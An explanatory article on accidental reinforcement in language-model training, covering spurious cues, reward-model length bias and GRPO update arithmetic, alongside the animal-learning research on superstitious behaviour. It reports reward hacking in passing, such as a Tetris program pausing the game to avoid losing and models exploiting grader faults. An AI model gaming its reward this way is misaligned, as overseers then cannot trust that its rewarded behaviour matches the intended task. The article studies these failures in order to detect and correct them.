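# Accidental reinforcement in AI training: how spurious cues get rewarded, how to detect them and how to retrain

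## What accidental reinforcement means in AI training

Accidental reinforcement occurs when a behaviour, or a response to some cue, is strengthened because it happened to coincide with reward, not because the people who set up the reward wanted it. The idea comes from the psychology of animal learning. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, an encyclopedia entry on a pigeon study, lists "adventitious reinforcement", "superstitious reinforcement" and "spurious correlation" as other names for it. Machine-learning researchers also use the last of these terms. The problem arises in AI because developers train large language models (the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT) partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed.

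Suppose a developer wants to train a model to choose between a web search and a calculator. She collects 1,000 practice questions. Half ask for facts and need the search, and the other half are sums with large numbers and need the calculator. The factual questions come from an old file, and the script that exported it put the tag "[short answer]" in front of every line. The sums have no tag. She rewards the model for each correct final answer, and its accuracy rises.

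At least two rules fit everything that happened in that training: "search when the question needs a fact" and "search when the tag is there".

| Question | Times in training | Tool the question needs | Tool under "search when the tag is there" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, with tag | 500 | search | search |
| Sum, without tag | 500 | calculator | calculator |
| Sum, with tag | 0 | calculator | search |
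| Factual, without tag | 0 | search | calculator |

The two rules differ only in the rows with a zero, so they earn the same reward. The model may learn either rule or a mixture, depending on which is easier to learn, and a fixed string at the start of the line is about as easy to learn as a feature can be. The tag is a spurious cue: a feature of the input that correlates with reward in training but is irrelevant to the intended task. This example is invented, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Spurious Tool Use*, and their models used web search on maths problems when a tag was present.

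### The training loop

Training by reward repeats one cycle many thousands of times. The model receives a prompt, here a question with or without its tag. It produces a rollout, which is one complete attempt at the task, including the reasoning, any tool calls and the answer. A grader then assigns the reward, usually a single number such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The grader may be a program that compares the answer with a key, a person, or another language model. Finally, the training algorithm updates the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes this update as a shift "to make good tokens more likely", where tokens are the fragments of words that a model writes one after another. But the grader in this example scores only the final answer, so a reward of 1 doesn't show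 which part of the rollout earned it.

Researchers call the model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. They write the probability of action a in situation s as π(a | s). Training strengthens an action in a situation when it raises this probability. For example, if π(search | tagged question) rises from 0.5 to 0.95 during training, training has strengthened searching on tagged questions.

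This is also why psychologists distinguish a reward from a reinforcer, which is an event that makes the behaviour before it more frequent. The encyclopedia article *Reinforcement* (2018) points out that one can deliver a reward without any evidence that it has changed behaviour. The number 1 in the developer's log is a reward, but she has to look at what the model does more often to find out whether it reinforced anything, and if so, what.

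Many qualities of an answer, such as tact or clarity, can't be checked against an answer key. To reward these qualities, developers ask people which of several answers they prefer and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the choice. Its prediction then serves as the reward, a signal that Lambert calls a proxy at best.

Developers also use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example outputs, often from earlier models. SFT involves no reward, but it can still pass on accidentally reinforced behavior because the model imitates whatever the examples contain. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that real data for supervised and preference-based training often contains spurious correlations, which come from biases and from quirks in how people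 built the dataset.

### Three things that accident can strengthen

In the tag case, training reinforces a response to a cue in the input. Learning theorists call such a cue a discriminative stimulus, which Oxford University Press' *Glossary* of learning and behaviour defines as a stimulus that signals whether or not a response will be reinforced. The cue need not play any causal part in the reinforcement. *Some Discriminative Functions of An Incidental Stimulus Adventitiously Associated with Reinforcement* (Cuellar, 1972) repeated a 1957 study in which Morse and Skinner found that a stimulus present by chance when a pigeon earned food could come to control its pecking.

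That literature distinguishes contingency, where a reward is more likely when a behaviour occurs than when it does not, from mere contiguity, where the two only occur close together in time. Searching has a real contingency with reward on factual questions because it raises the chance of a right answer, whereas the tag has no effect on that chance. Within the 1,000 training questions, however, the tag perfectly predicts when searching will succeed, so the training set provides no statistical reason to discount it.

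In some cases, training accidentally reinforces something the model itself does. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner wrote in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, as quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, that a reinforcer need not be "produced by" the response it follows. His best-known illustration was a set of pigeons that developed rituals while a machine fed them regardless of their behaviour. *Superstition in the Network*, a 2019 paper on game-playing programs, compares these pigeons with a program trained on a game in which the player pays a banker and receives a larger sum after a delay. The program ran to the banker and then back to one particular spot to wait for the payment.

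In a language model, an incidental habit may be as small as overusing one word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' overuse of goblins in metaphors to a reward for playful style. OpenAI also warns that a behaviour rewarded under one condition may spread to others.

A cue that regularly precedes a reward can become rewarding itself. Psychologists call such a cue a conditioned reinforcer. For example, a click that regularly precedes food can, after a while, train a dog without the food. A learner will act to obtain a conditioned reinforcer, whereas a cue like the tag affects when the learner acts. In the invented case, a model that took extra steps to make the tag appear would be a sign that the tag had become a conditioned reinforcer.

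*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the closest demonstration. The researchers trained an agent (a program that acts in an environment) on a maze game called Keys and Chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, but picking up a key earned nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys brought no reward and the detours took time.

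The result is consistent with keys having become a conditioned reinforcer but doesn't prove it. Keys were useful in training, so the agents' attraction to them was not purely accidental, and a simple tendency to head for any visible key would produce much the same paths. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives might explain their agents' behavior. A follow-up, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), illustrates how easy it is to miss that an agent values keys for their own sake. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, such an agent behaves almost like one that wants only chests. The two behave differently in levels with 10 keys and 3 chests.

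Language-model training has a more literal counterpart in the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. If people tended to choose the longer answer, the reward model can learn to give longer answers higher scores, whether or not anyone would have liked them. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) lists text style and answer length as typical features of this sort.

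### Reward hacking and shortcut learning

People often confuse accidental reinforcement with two related terms. One is reward hacking, which means exploiting a fault in the grader. In the formal definition given in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, developers train on a proxy reward R̂ because the true reward R is often unavailable, and hacking occurs when a policy maximises R̂ through loopholes while doing poorly on R. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates this with the parable of a bounty on cobra heads, which makes it profitable to breed cobras. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a purer case, in which a program that was supposed to learn Tetris paused the game so as never to lose.

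In the tag case, the problem is the choice of training questions, not the grader. The developer wants and rewards right answers, so R̂ and R agree on every training question. Langosco and colleagues showed how far the choice of training situations alone can mislead an agent in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to that end anyway. They called this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

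Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, with no change to the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. But more varied tasks would not fix the program that pauses Tetris, because its grader would still reward the pause. The practical reason to distinguish the two problems is that they need different fixes.

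Shortcut learning is the older term, from the study of classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Their examples include a model that recognised cows by the grass around them and one that detected pneumonia partly by identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray. They also trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where each shape appeared only in certain corners. The network learned to rely on the corners, which went undetected in tests on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved.

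The logic is the same as with the tag, and responding to a spurious cue can fairly be called shortcut learning through reward. A classifier has only one output, so a bad rule produces a wrong label once the cue and the category stop occurring together. Yang and colleagues point out that in a tool-using model, the shortcut instead affects an intermediate decision, which tool to call, and may not change the answer. Incidental habits have almost no counterpart in classifiers, because a model that can only print "cow" or "not cow" can't overuse a particular word.

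Published usage is looser than these definitions. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats reward hacking, goal misgeneralization and shortcut learning as names for the same behaviour. The online essay *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* distinguishes learning from spurious features from a misspecified reward, but shows how one leads to the other. If an irrelevant feature sways a judge even slightly, the winning answers will tend to have more of it.

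Answer length is an example that fits all of these categories. Lambert notes that people who compare answers quickly may mistake a long answer for a thorough one. The reward model then learns to use length to predict which answer people prefer. The language model at first writes long answers only some of the time, but they score higher, so it writes them more often. It is then exploiting a fault in its grader, the reward model, though no step required it to search for loopholes. In such cases, it is more useful to ask whether the fault lies in the tasks or in the grader than to ask which category it belongs to.

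### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

All three kinds of accident can occur even when the final answer is right. Yang and colleagues observe that an agent can call a search it does not need, ignore the result and still answer correctly. If reward depends only on the answer, the needless search does not lower the reward, so training does not discourage it. An irrelevant mention of a goblin does not make an explanation false either, and OpenAI contrasts this habit with ordinary bugs, which show up as a falling test score. An agent that seeks keys for their own sake still opens many chests, at least where keys are scarce.

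*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* attributes the gap to a reward that depends only on whether the final answer matches the solution, while the true reward would also depend on whether the process was complete and sound. Evidence about the process therefore has to come from which tool the model called, which words it repeats, what path it took, and whether any of this changes when only the cue changes.

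### The order of work

The checks run from cheap to expensive, and the early ones can spare a developer the later ones.

1. Check the tasks. Before training, look for features that go along with the action that succeeds. A simple count of tags by question type would have shown 500 against 0.
2. Check the grader. Give it answers of equal quality that differ in length, format or tone, and see whether the scores differ.
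3. Trace odd habits. If the model has picked up a strange word or routine, find out whether the grader scored rollouts that contain it more highly, and whether it was already present in the SFT examples.
4. Test the cue. A correlation in the data proves only that the model had the opportunity to learn it. The test uses counterfactual pairs, inputs that are identical except that one contains the suspected cue. For the tag, this means the same sum with and without "[short answer]", and a count of searches as well as of right answers.
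5. Choose a remedy that fits the place of the fault. Tags on half of the sums and half of the factual questions would break the link in the tasks, but would not repair a reward model that likes long answers. A model that has already learned the cue may need retraining as well.
6. Retest, with the original pairs and with new ones. A model that no longer reacts to "[short answer]" may still react to "[brief reply]".

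## What the experiments on animals showed

Skinner's ritual-performing pigeons are the standard example of accidental reinforcement. Later researchers who repeated his experiment and kept fuller records mostly concluded that something else caused the rituals. The dispute is about how strongly a reward can reinforce behaviour that it follows only by coincidence.

### Skinner's pigeons

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner reported how hungry pigeons behaved when food arrived at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. He kept each bird at 75% of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. A timer swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at a time, often every 15 seconds.

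Six of the eight birds developed responses so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made pecking or brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. Skinner had not seen any of these responses to any noticeable degree before the regular feeding began.

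He explained them as a feedback loop. The bird tends to repeat whatever it was doing when the hopper appeared. This makes the next feeding more likely to coincide with the same behavior, which strengthens it further. The loop works only if food returns before the response has faded. An interval of 15 seconds was very effective and a minute much less so, partly because the bird repeats the response more times without reward during a long wait.

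Skinner fed one pigeon every minute, whatever it did. The bird began turning its head sharply to the left, and over many hours this movement grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. Skinner recorded the hops with a drum-like device under the bird. After each feeding, the bird paused for 10 to 20 seconds and then hopped rapidly until food came, as pigeons do when they have to earn food at fixed intervals. When Skinner ended the feedings, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly stopped.

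The evidence for this famous claim is thin. Steele notes that Skinner's paper omits the number of sessions and how closely each response preceded food. In their review of the dispute, *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022) point out that the record of the hopping bird is Skinner's only quantitative data. Skinner also conceded that food every 15 seconds in effect rewards the limited set of things that pigeons often do 15 seconds after eating. On that reading, the rituals came from that limited set rather than from everything a pigeon can do.

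### A light that happened to be on

In 1957 W. H. Morse and Skinner tested whether a stimulus could gain control over behaviour by the same kind of accident. As Cuellar describes the experiment, a pigeon pecked an orange disc for food, which became available at irregular intervals averaging 30 minutes. Once an hour the disc turned blue for four minutes. The blue light had no connection with the food schedule, but it came to affect the rate of pecking. In some cases pecking dropped to a low level while the light was blue, and in others it was consistently faster.

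The blue light is the closest animal precedent for a spurious cue, and its effect could have arisen by chance. Food was due about every 30 minutes, so a four-minute light would coincide with a delivery only once in seven or eight presentations. One or two early coincidences could teach the bird to peck more during the blue light, while a run of presentations without food could teach it to peck less. The excerpt in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 41* calls the first outcome a "positive sensory superstition".

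The negative version, in which the bird stops pecking under the blue light, can sustain itself. If food becomes available while the light is on, the bird gets it only with its first peck after the light goes off, which reinforces the pattern. If the bird never pecks under the blue light, it can't learn that pecking then would also produce food.

Cuellar repeated the experiment in 1972 with two pigeons, after dropping a third that never reached a steady rate of pecking. Food became available about once a minute. In each session of about an hour, a red light came on four times, for 30 seconds or a minute each time. Over 45 sessions, both birds sometimes pecked faster under the red light and sometimes slower. One bird kept to the same direction for several sessions before changing, the other could change from one presentation to the next, and neither settled on one direction. The replication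 therefore supports a real but unstable influence of the light on pecking.

Accidental reinforcement may not fully explain the slower pecking, because both birds slowed down most when the red light first appeared, before many coincidences could have occurred. Cuellar suggested that the novelty of the light disrupted their pecking and that accidental reinforcement then kept it low.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez also object that autoshaping could explain the faster pecking under a coloured light. In autoshaping, pigeons start to peck a disc that regularly lights up shortly before food, even though pecking earns no reward, and they continue even when each peck cancels the food. The faster pecking may therefore come from the pairing of light with food rather than from reinforcement of the pecks. That would change the mechanism but not the practical lesson, since the pairing in the 1957 study was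 just as accidental. Autoshaping also explains the slower pecking less easily.

### Contingency and contiguity

Skinner's account needs only contiguity between response and food. His critics argue that learning depends on contingency, which psychologists measure as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(reward | response) − P(reward | no response)

Suppose an observer divides a session into 400 one-second periods and records whether the pigeon turned and whether food arrived in each. The table compares a machine that feeds the bird only for turning with one that also gives food without requiring a turn.

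| Machine | What the bird did | Periods with food | Periods without food | Probability of food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food only for turning | Turned | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Food only for turning | Did not turn | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Free food as well | Turned | 20 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Free food as well | Did not turn | 60 | 240 | 0.2 |

Turning coincides with food 20 times on both machines, so contiguity is the same. But ΔP is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2 on the first machine and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 on the second, where the bird is just as likely to get food standing still.

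Experimenters create the second situation on purpose and call it contingency degradation. *Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* used the same probabilities with people, who pressed buttons to tilt a faulty vending machine. One snack dropped as often without a press as after one. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had a 1-in-20 chance of getting a pellet each second, whether or not they pressed a lever.

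According to a letter on the *Predictable Peckers* page of the psychology magazine Observer, animals do not keep responding reliably when reward is equally likely with and without the response. The letter cites a 1980 experiment by Hammond, among others, as evidence that contiguity (reward closely following a response) is not enough to maintain the response. If it were, adding free food, delivered without the response, should make no difference, because food would still follow the response just as often.

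The letter treats this as a refutation of Skinner, but a ΔP of zero over the long run doesn't mean that ΔP is zero in every short stretch of a session. Suppose the bird turns in 5 of the first 20 seconds, and food arrives by chance in 2 of those 5 and in 1 of the other 15. ΔP is then 0.40 − 0.07 = 0.33. An animal that learns from few observations could pick up a contingency that doesn't exist, and the same could happen when language models are trained with random rewards. More observations should correct the error if the animal keeps trying both options, which the pigeon that stopped pecking under the blue light did not do.

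Pigeons can tell fairly well whether they caused something. In 1978 Peter Killeen gave them a lit key that sometimes went dark because they had pecked it and sometimes went dark by itself. The birds then chose between two side keys, one correct for each case, and chose correctly in 80–90% of trials. They favored whichever answer earned the larger reward, and were more likely to choose the key meaning they had caused the change if they had pecked very recently.

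In 2023, Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe repeated the test with six pigeons and several kinds of event (*Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*). The birds were most accurate when the event was a light going off and least accurate when it was food, which Skinner had used, even after extra training. Gomes-Ng and her colleagues nevertheless agree with Killeen that animals may act as if they control an outcome because something biases them to, even when they can tell that they don't.

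### Rituals or foraging

In *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971), Staddon and Simmelhag repeated Skinner's procedure and kept much better records. Four pigeons received free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, for 72 to 137 daily sessions each. An observer logged their behaviour with push buttons, so the researchers could calculate how often each activity occurred in each second after a feeding.

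The behaviour settled into two classes, which Staddon and Simmelhag called interim activities and the terminal response. Interim activities filled the first part of the wait. The birds turned, flapped their wings, pecked the floor or side-stepped along the wall, and these activities differed from bird to bird. They rarely coincided with food, so food could hardly have reinforced them by contiguity. The terminal response, in almost every case, was pecking at the wall around the hopper. It began six to eight seconds after food on the 12-second schedule and usually lasted until the next delivery. Further tests in which a bird had to peck a key for its food produced much the same pattern.

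One pigeon, Bird 49, is especially hard to reconcile with Skinner's loop. Steele reports that during its first seven sessions, the bird spent over 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the hopper opening. No response could have been followed more closely by food. The bird then abruptly switched to pecking the wall, which it had seldom done before, and pecking remained its main response for the next 29 sessions.

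Staddon and Simmelhag attributed most of the pecking to stimulus substitution, a Pavlovian process in which a signal for food comes to trigger the same response as food. Here the signal was the passage of time, and pigeons respond to grain by pecking.

In *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (1985), Timberlake and Lucas found a problem with that account too. They gave four pigeons food every 15 seconds, and within two sessions all four were doing nearly the same thing. The birds often circled away from the hopper when it closed, then returned to its wall and moved along it, bobbing their heads, stepping from side to side and bumping it with their breasts, but never pecking it. Many of Skinner's rituals, including the head-bobbing and the pendulum swing, were recognisable as parts of this routine, but they were not unique to individual birds.

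Timberlake and Lucas proposed that frequent food sets off the movements a species normally uses to search for food, and that the surroundings determine which movements appear. When they moved the hopper to the middle of the floor in a large chamber, the pigeons circled it, as they do when they forage on the ground.

If that is right, different species should have different "superstitions". *Superstition revisited* (Fernandez and Timberlake, 2020) tested male and female pigeons, roller pigeons, ring-necked doves and bantam chickens. Individual birds did not develop their own rituals in any of these groups. The doves behaved much like pigeons, but the chickens almost exclusively scratched and pecked at the floor, which is how their wild counterparts forage.

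| | Accidental reinforcement | Stimulus substitution | Foraging behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed cause | An action happened to precede food | Elapsed time signals food | Frequent food sets off a search routine |
| Expected just before food | Whatever the bird did at early feedings | Pecking | Search movements that suit the cage |
| Expected differences | Large between individuals | Small between individuals | Small within a species, larger between species |
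| Main difficulty | Birds behaved alike, and Bird 49 dropped a response that reliably preceded food | Timberlake and Lucas's first four birds never pecked the wall | Earlier training also affects what birds do |

The foraging account fits this evidence best. It predicts that different birds will behave similarly, which Skinner's theory does not, and it is compatible with different terminal responses in different cages.

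### What remains of Skinner's view

Skinner stood by his "original observation". In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's excerpt *Upon Further Reflection. Chapter 11*, he says he is "quite sure" of it and often repeated it as a lecture demonstration. A demonstration with one hungry pigeon can show that a ritual appears, but not that another pigeon would have developed a different one.

Better support comes from experiments that first make food depend on a response and then remove that dependence. Cuellar describes one by Herrnstein and Morse, who first rewarded a pigeon for pecking at 11-second intervals and then fed it every 11 seconds whether or not it pecked. The bird pecked slightly less often, but still pecked a good deal over 21 daily sessions. Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite several studies in which three earned rewards were enough to keep a response going after food no longer depended on it.

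Researchers disagree about how often free food maintains a trained behavior. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite many studies in which pecking declined once food was free, often almost to zero, and they consider lasting maintenance rare. Fernandez also co-wrote the 2020 foraging study, so the review is not neutral. But Timberlake and Lucas ran their own test with two pigeons trained to peck the wall and two trained to turn. Once food was free, the pecking soon fell to zero or close to it, while the turning declined but did not stop.

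Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988), in *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, offer the most informative compromise. They used cameras to track the heads of three pigeons through four phases:

1. Food came free every 15 seconds. All three birds moved back and forth near the feeder wall, as Timberlake and Lucas would predict.
2. The birds had to earn food by raising their heads into an invisible sphere, 3 cm across, near the back of the chamber. None of them had done this before.
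3. Food became free again. After a feeding the birds now tended to move towards the sphere, and then returned to the feeder wall before the next one. Two of them did so in a reliable sequence, the third less consistently.
4. Food stopped, and both parts of the sequence eventually disappeared.

The second free-food phase lasted 20 to 33 sessions, so the detour was more than a brief after-effect. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that the two movements had formed a chain that the free food at its end kept reinforcing. Earlier reward had shaped the start of the wait, and other factors, such as the approach of food, shaped its end.

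People seem no more prone to such rituals than animals. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which 20 students could operate three levers while rewards arrived regardless of what they did. Only three students developed consistent superstitious behaviour. Overall, the evidence supports a narrower claim than Skinner's. Coincidental rewards can prolong a response that an animal already makes often, especially one that used to bring rewards. There is much less evidence that they create new, arbitrary habits.

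### The trainer's clicker

For animal trainers, accidental reinforcement is a problem of timing. A dog sits, the trainer reaches into her pocket, and by the time the food arrives the dog is standing up again. Cuellar's survey of earlier research describes the same problem in the laboratory, where the longer food is delayed, the more it strengthens whatever the animal does during the delay.

A clicker, a small box that makes a sharp click when pressed, lets a trainer mark the right behaviour the instant it happens. Repeatedly pairing the click with treats makes it a conditioned reinforcer, so the trainer can click as the dog sits and then take a second or two to find the treat. If treats stop following the click altogether, it gradually stops reinforcing behaviour.

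A badly timed marker strengthens the wrong behavior just as efficiently. Cuellar cites a warning from Ferster and Skinner about teaching a pigeon to peck a key. If the experimenter rewards the bird as its head moves past the key, the bird may start swinging its head like a pendulum, a habit that persists for a long time and leaves less time for pecking.

Conditioned reinforcers can also follow a response by accident. In a 1955 study by Morse, one stimulus signalled that responses would earn food and another that they would not. The first stimulus had itself become a reinforcer, so when it appeared regardless of behaviour, it strengthened whatever the animal had just been doing. Usually this was the response that the food had trained, made at a time when it earned nothing. The schedule was at fault, but an observer might conclude that the animal couldn't tell the two stimuli apart. One remedy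 that Cuellar mentions is to leave an adequate delay before the first stimulus comes on.

### Clever Hans and the detection dogs

The experimenters in these studies knew which stimuli they had introduced. The classic case of a cue that nobody knew about is a horse called Clever Hans. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, taught him in Berlin in the early 1900s to answer questions, including sums, by tapping a hoof. Von Osten rewarded correct answers with food. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery.

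The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. In some trials, the questioner held up a card without having seen the number on it. In others, two people each whispered a number to the horse, so neither knew the sum. Hans was right nearly every time when the questioner knew the answer, and less than one time in ten when the questioner didn't. He also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner.

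Pfungst then identified the cue. People who had asked a question leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements deliberately, without asking anything. He had now shown that Hans failed without the cue and that the cue alone was enough to produce the performance.

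Unlike the food in Skinner's cage, Hans's reward depended on his behavior, since he earned it by stopping his taps when the questioner's head moved. The movement was a spurious cue only because von Osten meant to teach arithmetic. Asking more questions of the same kind could never have revealed that Hans was relying on it, as long as the questioner knew the answers.

Lisa Lit, Julie Schweitzer and Anita Oberbauer applied similar reasoning to search dogs in *Handler Beliefs Affect Scent Detection Dog Outcomes* (2011). Eighteen teams, each a handler and a dog trained to find drugs or explosives, made eight short searches each. The researchers told the handlers that in some searches a piece of paper would mark the location of a target scent. They hid food and toys in some searches to attract the dogs. There was no target scent in any search, so every alert was a false alarm.

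The handlers reported 225 alerts, and only 21 of the 144 searches produced none. When there was a paper marker, they reported more alerts beside it than elsewhere. The markers, which meant something only to the people, influenced the location of alerts more than the food and toys did. But the study relied on the handlers to say when a dog had alerted, so it can't distinguish dogs that responded to their handlers from handlers who saw an alert because they expected one. It also doesn't measure how well the teams would have found a real scent.

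### Extinction and the return of old habits

The obvious way to get rid of an unwanted response is to stop rewarding it. This worked on Skinner's hopping pigeon, but incompletely. After the 10,000 hops, the bird had hardly moved for 20 minutes when Skinner restarted the timed feedings, which still did not depend on what it did. The first feeding had a slight effect, the second a greater one, and the hop soon returned to its old rate. When he extinguished the hop again and restarted the feedings, the bird developed a different response, walking around the cage, and the hop never came back.

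Later research, much of it by the American psychologist Mark Bouton, made such returns predictable. In a typical experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food in chamber A. The experimenter then moves the rat to chamber B, which has a different smell and floor. Pressing no longer earns food there, and the rat eventually stops. Back in chamber A, the rat starts to press again, although pressing still earns nothing. Bouton calls this renewal. It can also occur, usually more weakly, when the rat enters a third chamber where it has never pressed the lever.

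A response can also return because time has passed, which Pavlov called spontaneous recovery, or because the animal gets a few rewards without responding, which psychologists call reinstatement. None of this would happen if extinction erased the original learning. In his review *Context and Behavioral Processes in Extinction* (2004), Bouton argues that the animal keeps what it first learned and also learns that the response no longer brings a reward. This second lesson depends far more on context, so the original habit transfers fairly easily to new places, while its suppression is strongest where extinction took place.

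Chamber B is therefore the least informative place to check whether the rat's lever-pressing has gone. A convincing test has to include both chamber A and a chamber the rat has never seen, as well as a second visit after some time.

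## How a training update rewards what merely happened to be present

Developers choose the rule by which reward changes a language model, so they can calculate what a given reward will strengthen, including parts of a rollout that did not contribute to it. Nobody can write down the corresponding rule for how food changes a pigeon's behaviour.

### The update rule

The simplest rule is the policy gradient. After each rollout, the training program changes the model's parameters θ as follows:

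θ ← θ + η · r · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ)

Here r is the reward, yₜ is the token at position t, and hₜ is the prompt plus everything the model wrote before that token. The term ∇ log π(yₜ | hₜ) is the direction to move the parameters to make yₜ more likely after hₜ, and the learning rate η sets the step size. A reward of 1 therefore makes every token of the rollout slightly more likely, and a reward of 0 changes nothing.

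Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for problems with checkable answers, replaces r with an advantage. The model produces a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, and rollout i gets

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of four rollouts with rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, whose advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The update makes a rollout's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is 0.

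*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that GRPO gives the whole rollout a single value, so a token's advantage does not depend on its position. In a correct solution of 300 tokens, the step that solved the problem, a needless remark and the word "the" all get the same +1.

### A verbal tic in eight rollouts

Suppose a model answers one maths question eight times and gets it right four times. The mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Four of the eight rollouts contain the phrase "let's dive in", a verbal tic that has no effect on whether the answer is right. The net push on the tic is the sum of the advantages of the rollouts that contain it.

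| Correct rollouts with the tic | Wrong rollouts with the tic | Possible arrangements | Net push on the tic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | +4 |
| 3 | 1 | 16 | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | 36 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 | −2 |
| 0 | 4 | 1 | −4 |

If four of eight rollouts have right answers and a tic appears in four of the eight, there are 70 ways the tic can be distributed. In 34 of them (49%), it falls unevenly between right and wrong answers, so the update makes the tic more or less common even though it has no effect on whether an answer is right.

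The net push is closely related to ΔP, the measure of contingency from animal research. If n₁ rollouts contain the tic, n₀ do not, and s is the standard deviation of the rewards, then

net push = n₁ · n₀ / (G · s) × ΔP

In the row where three correct answers and one wrong answer contain the tic, ΔP is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. Multiplying this by 16 / (8 × 0.5) = 4 gives the +2 in the table. GRPO responds to contingency and not just to coincidence, but it estimates the contingency from eight cases, so it can go wrong in the same way as an animal that learns from the first 20 seconds of a session.

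### Why chance pushes cancel, and how far

Every arrangement in the table has a mirror image with the opposite push. If the tic is unrelated to success, the two are equally likely, so the average push is zero. Mao and colleagues prove this more generally for rewards set by a coin flip. Swapping all the ones and zeros in a group gives an equally likely set of rewards and reverses every advantage, so for any given set of rollouts the two updates cancel.

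When rewards are random, common habits gain no edge from being present more often when a reward arrives. The slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025), a study of training with random rewards, call the idea that they do intuitive but inaccurate. If six of eight rollouts share a habit, a coin flip for each will on average reward three of the six and one of the other two. But it will also leave three of the six without a reward, and GRPO pushes those down as hard as it pushes the rewarded ones up.

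Chance pushes cancel on average, but they can still add up in a particular training run. In the example, the standard deviation of the push is about 1.5 per group. If the tic stays equally common, the accumulated chance push grows with the square root of the number of groups, to about 15 after 100 groups and 150 after 10,000. The push from a real association grows in proportion to the number of groups. If answers with the tic earned the reward just 5 percentage points more often, the average push would be about 0.2 per group, or 20 after 100 groups and 2,000 after 10,000. Luck can therefore matter a good deal in a short run, but a slight bias will usually outweigh it in a long one.

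Chance can also remove a habit permanently. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so a tic that appears in all eight rollouts or in none gets no net reinforcement. Once a phrase becomes so rare that the model never produces it in training, reward cannot directly bring it back, just as Skinner's pigeon could not learn that pecking under the blue light would have been rewarded.

Average behaviour can also drift when the pushes are balanced. Mao and colleagues show that this can result from the size of the updates combined with the curvature of the relation between parameters and behaviour. For example, suppose a tic has a probability of 20% and its log-odds move by 1 in either direction, a far larger step than a real update would make. The probability becomes 40% or 8%, for an average of 24%.

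### Pushes that do not cancel

Some accidental pushes all point the same way. One source is the sharing of parameters between behaviours. The program doesn't store a separate probability for each phrase, so an update that strengthens one behaviour also changes others. To a first approximation, strengthening behaviour b changes the log-probability of behaviour c by

η · A · (∇ log π(b) · ∇ log π(c))

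The product in brackets is positive when the parameter changes that make b more likely also make c more likely. If friendly explanations and "let's dive in" depend partly on the same parameters, rewarding friendliness will make the phrase more common, even if no rewarded rollout contains it.

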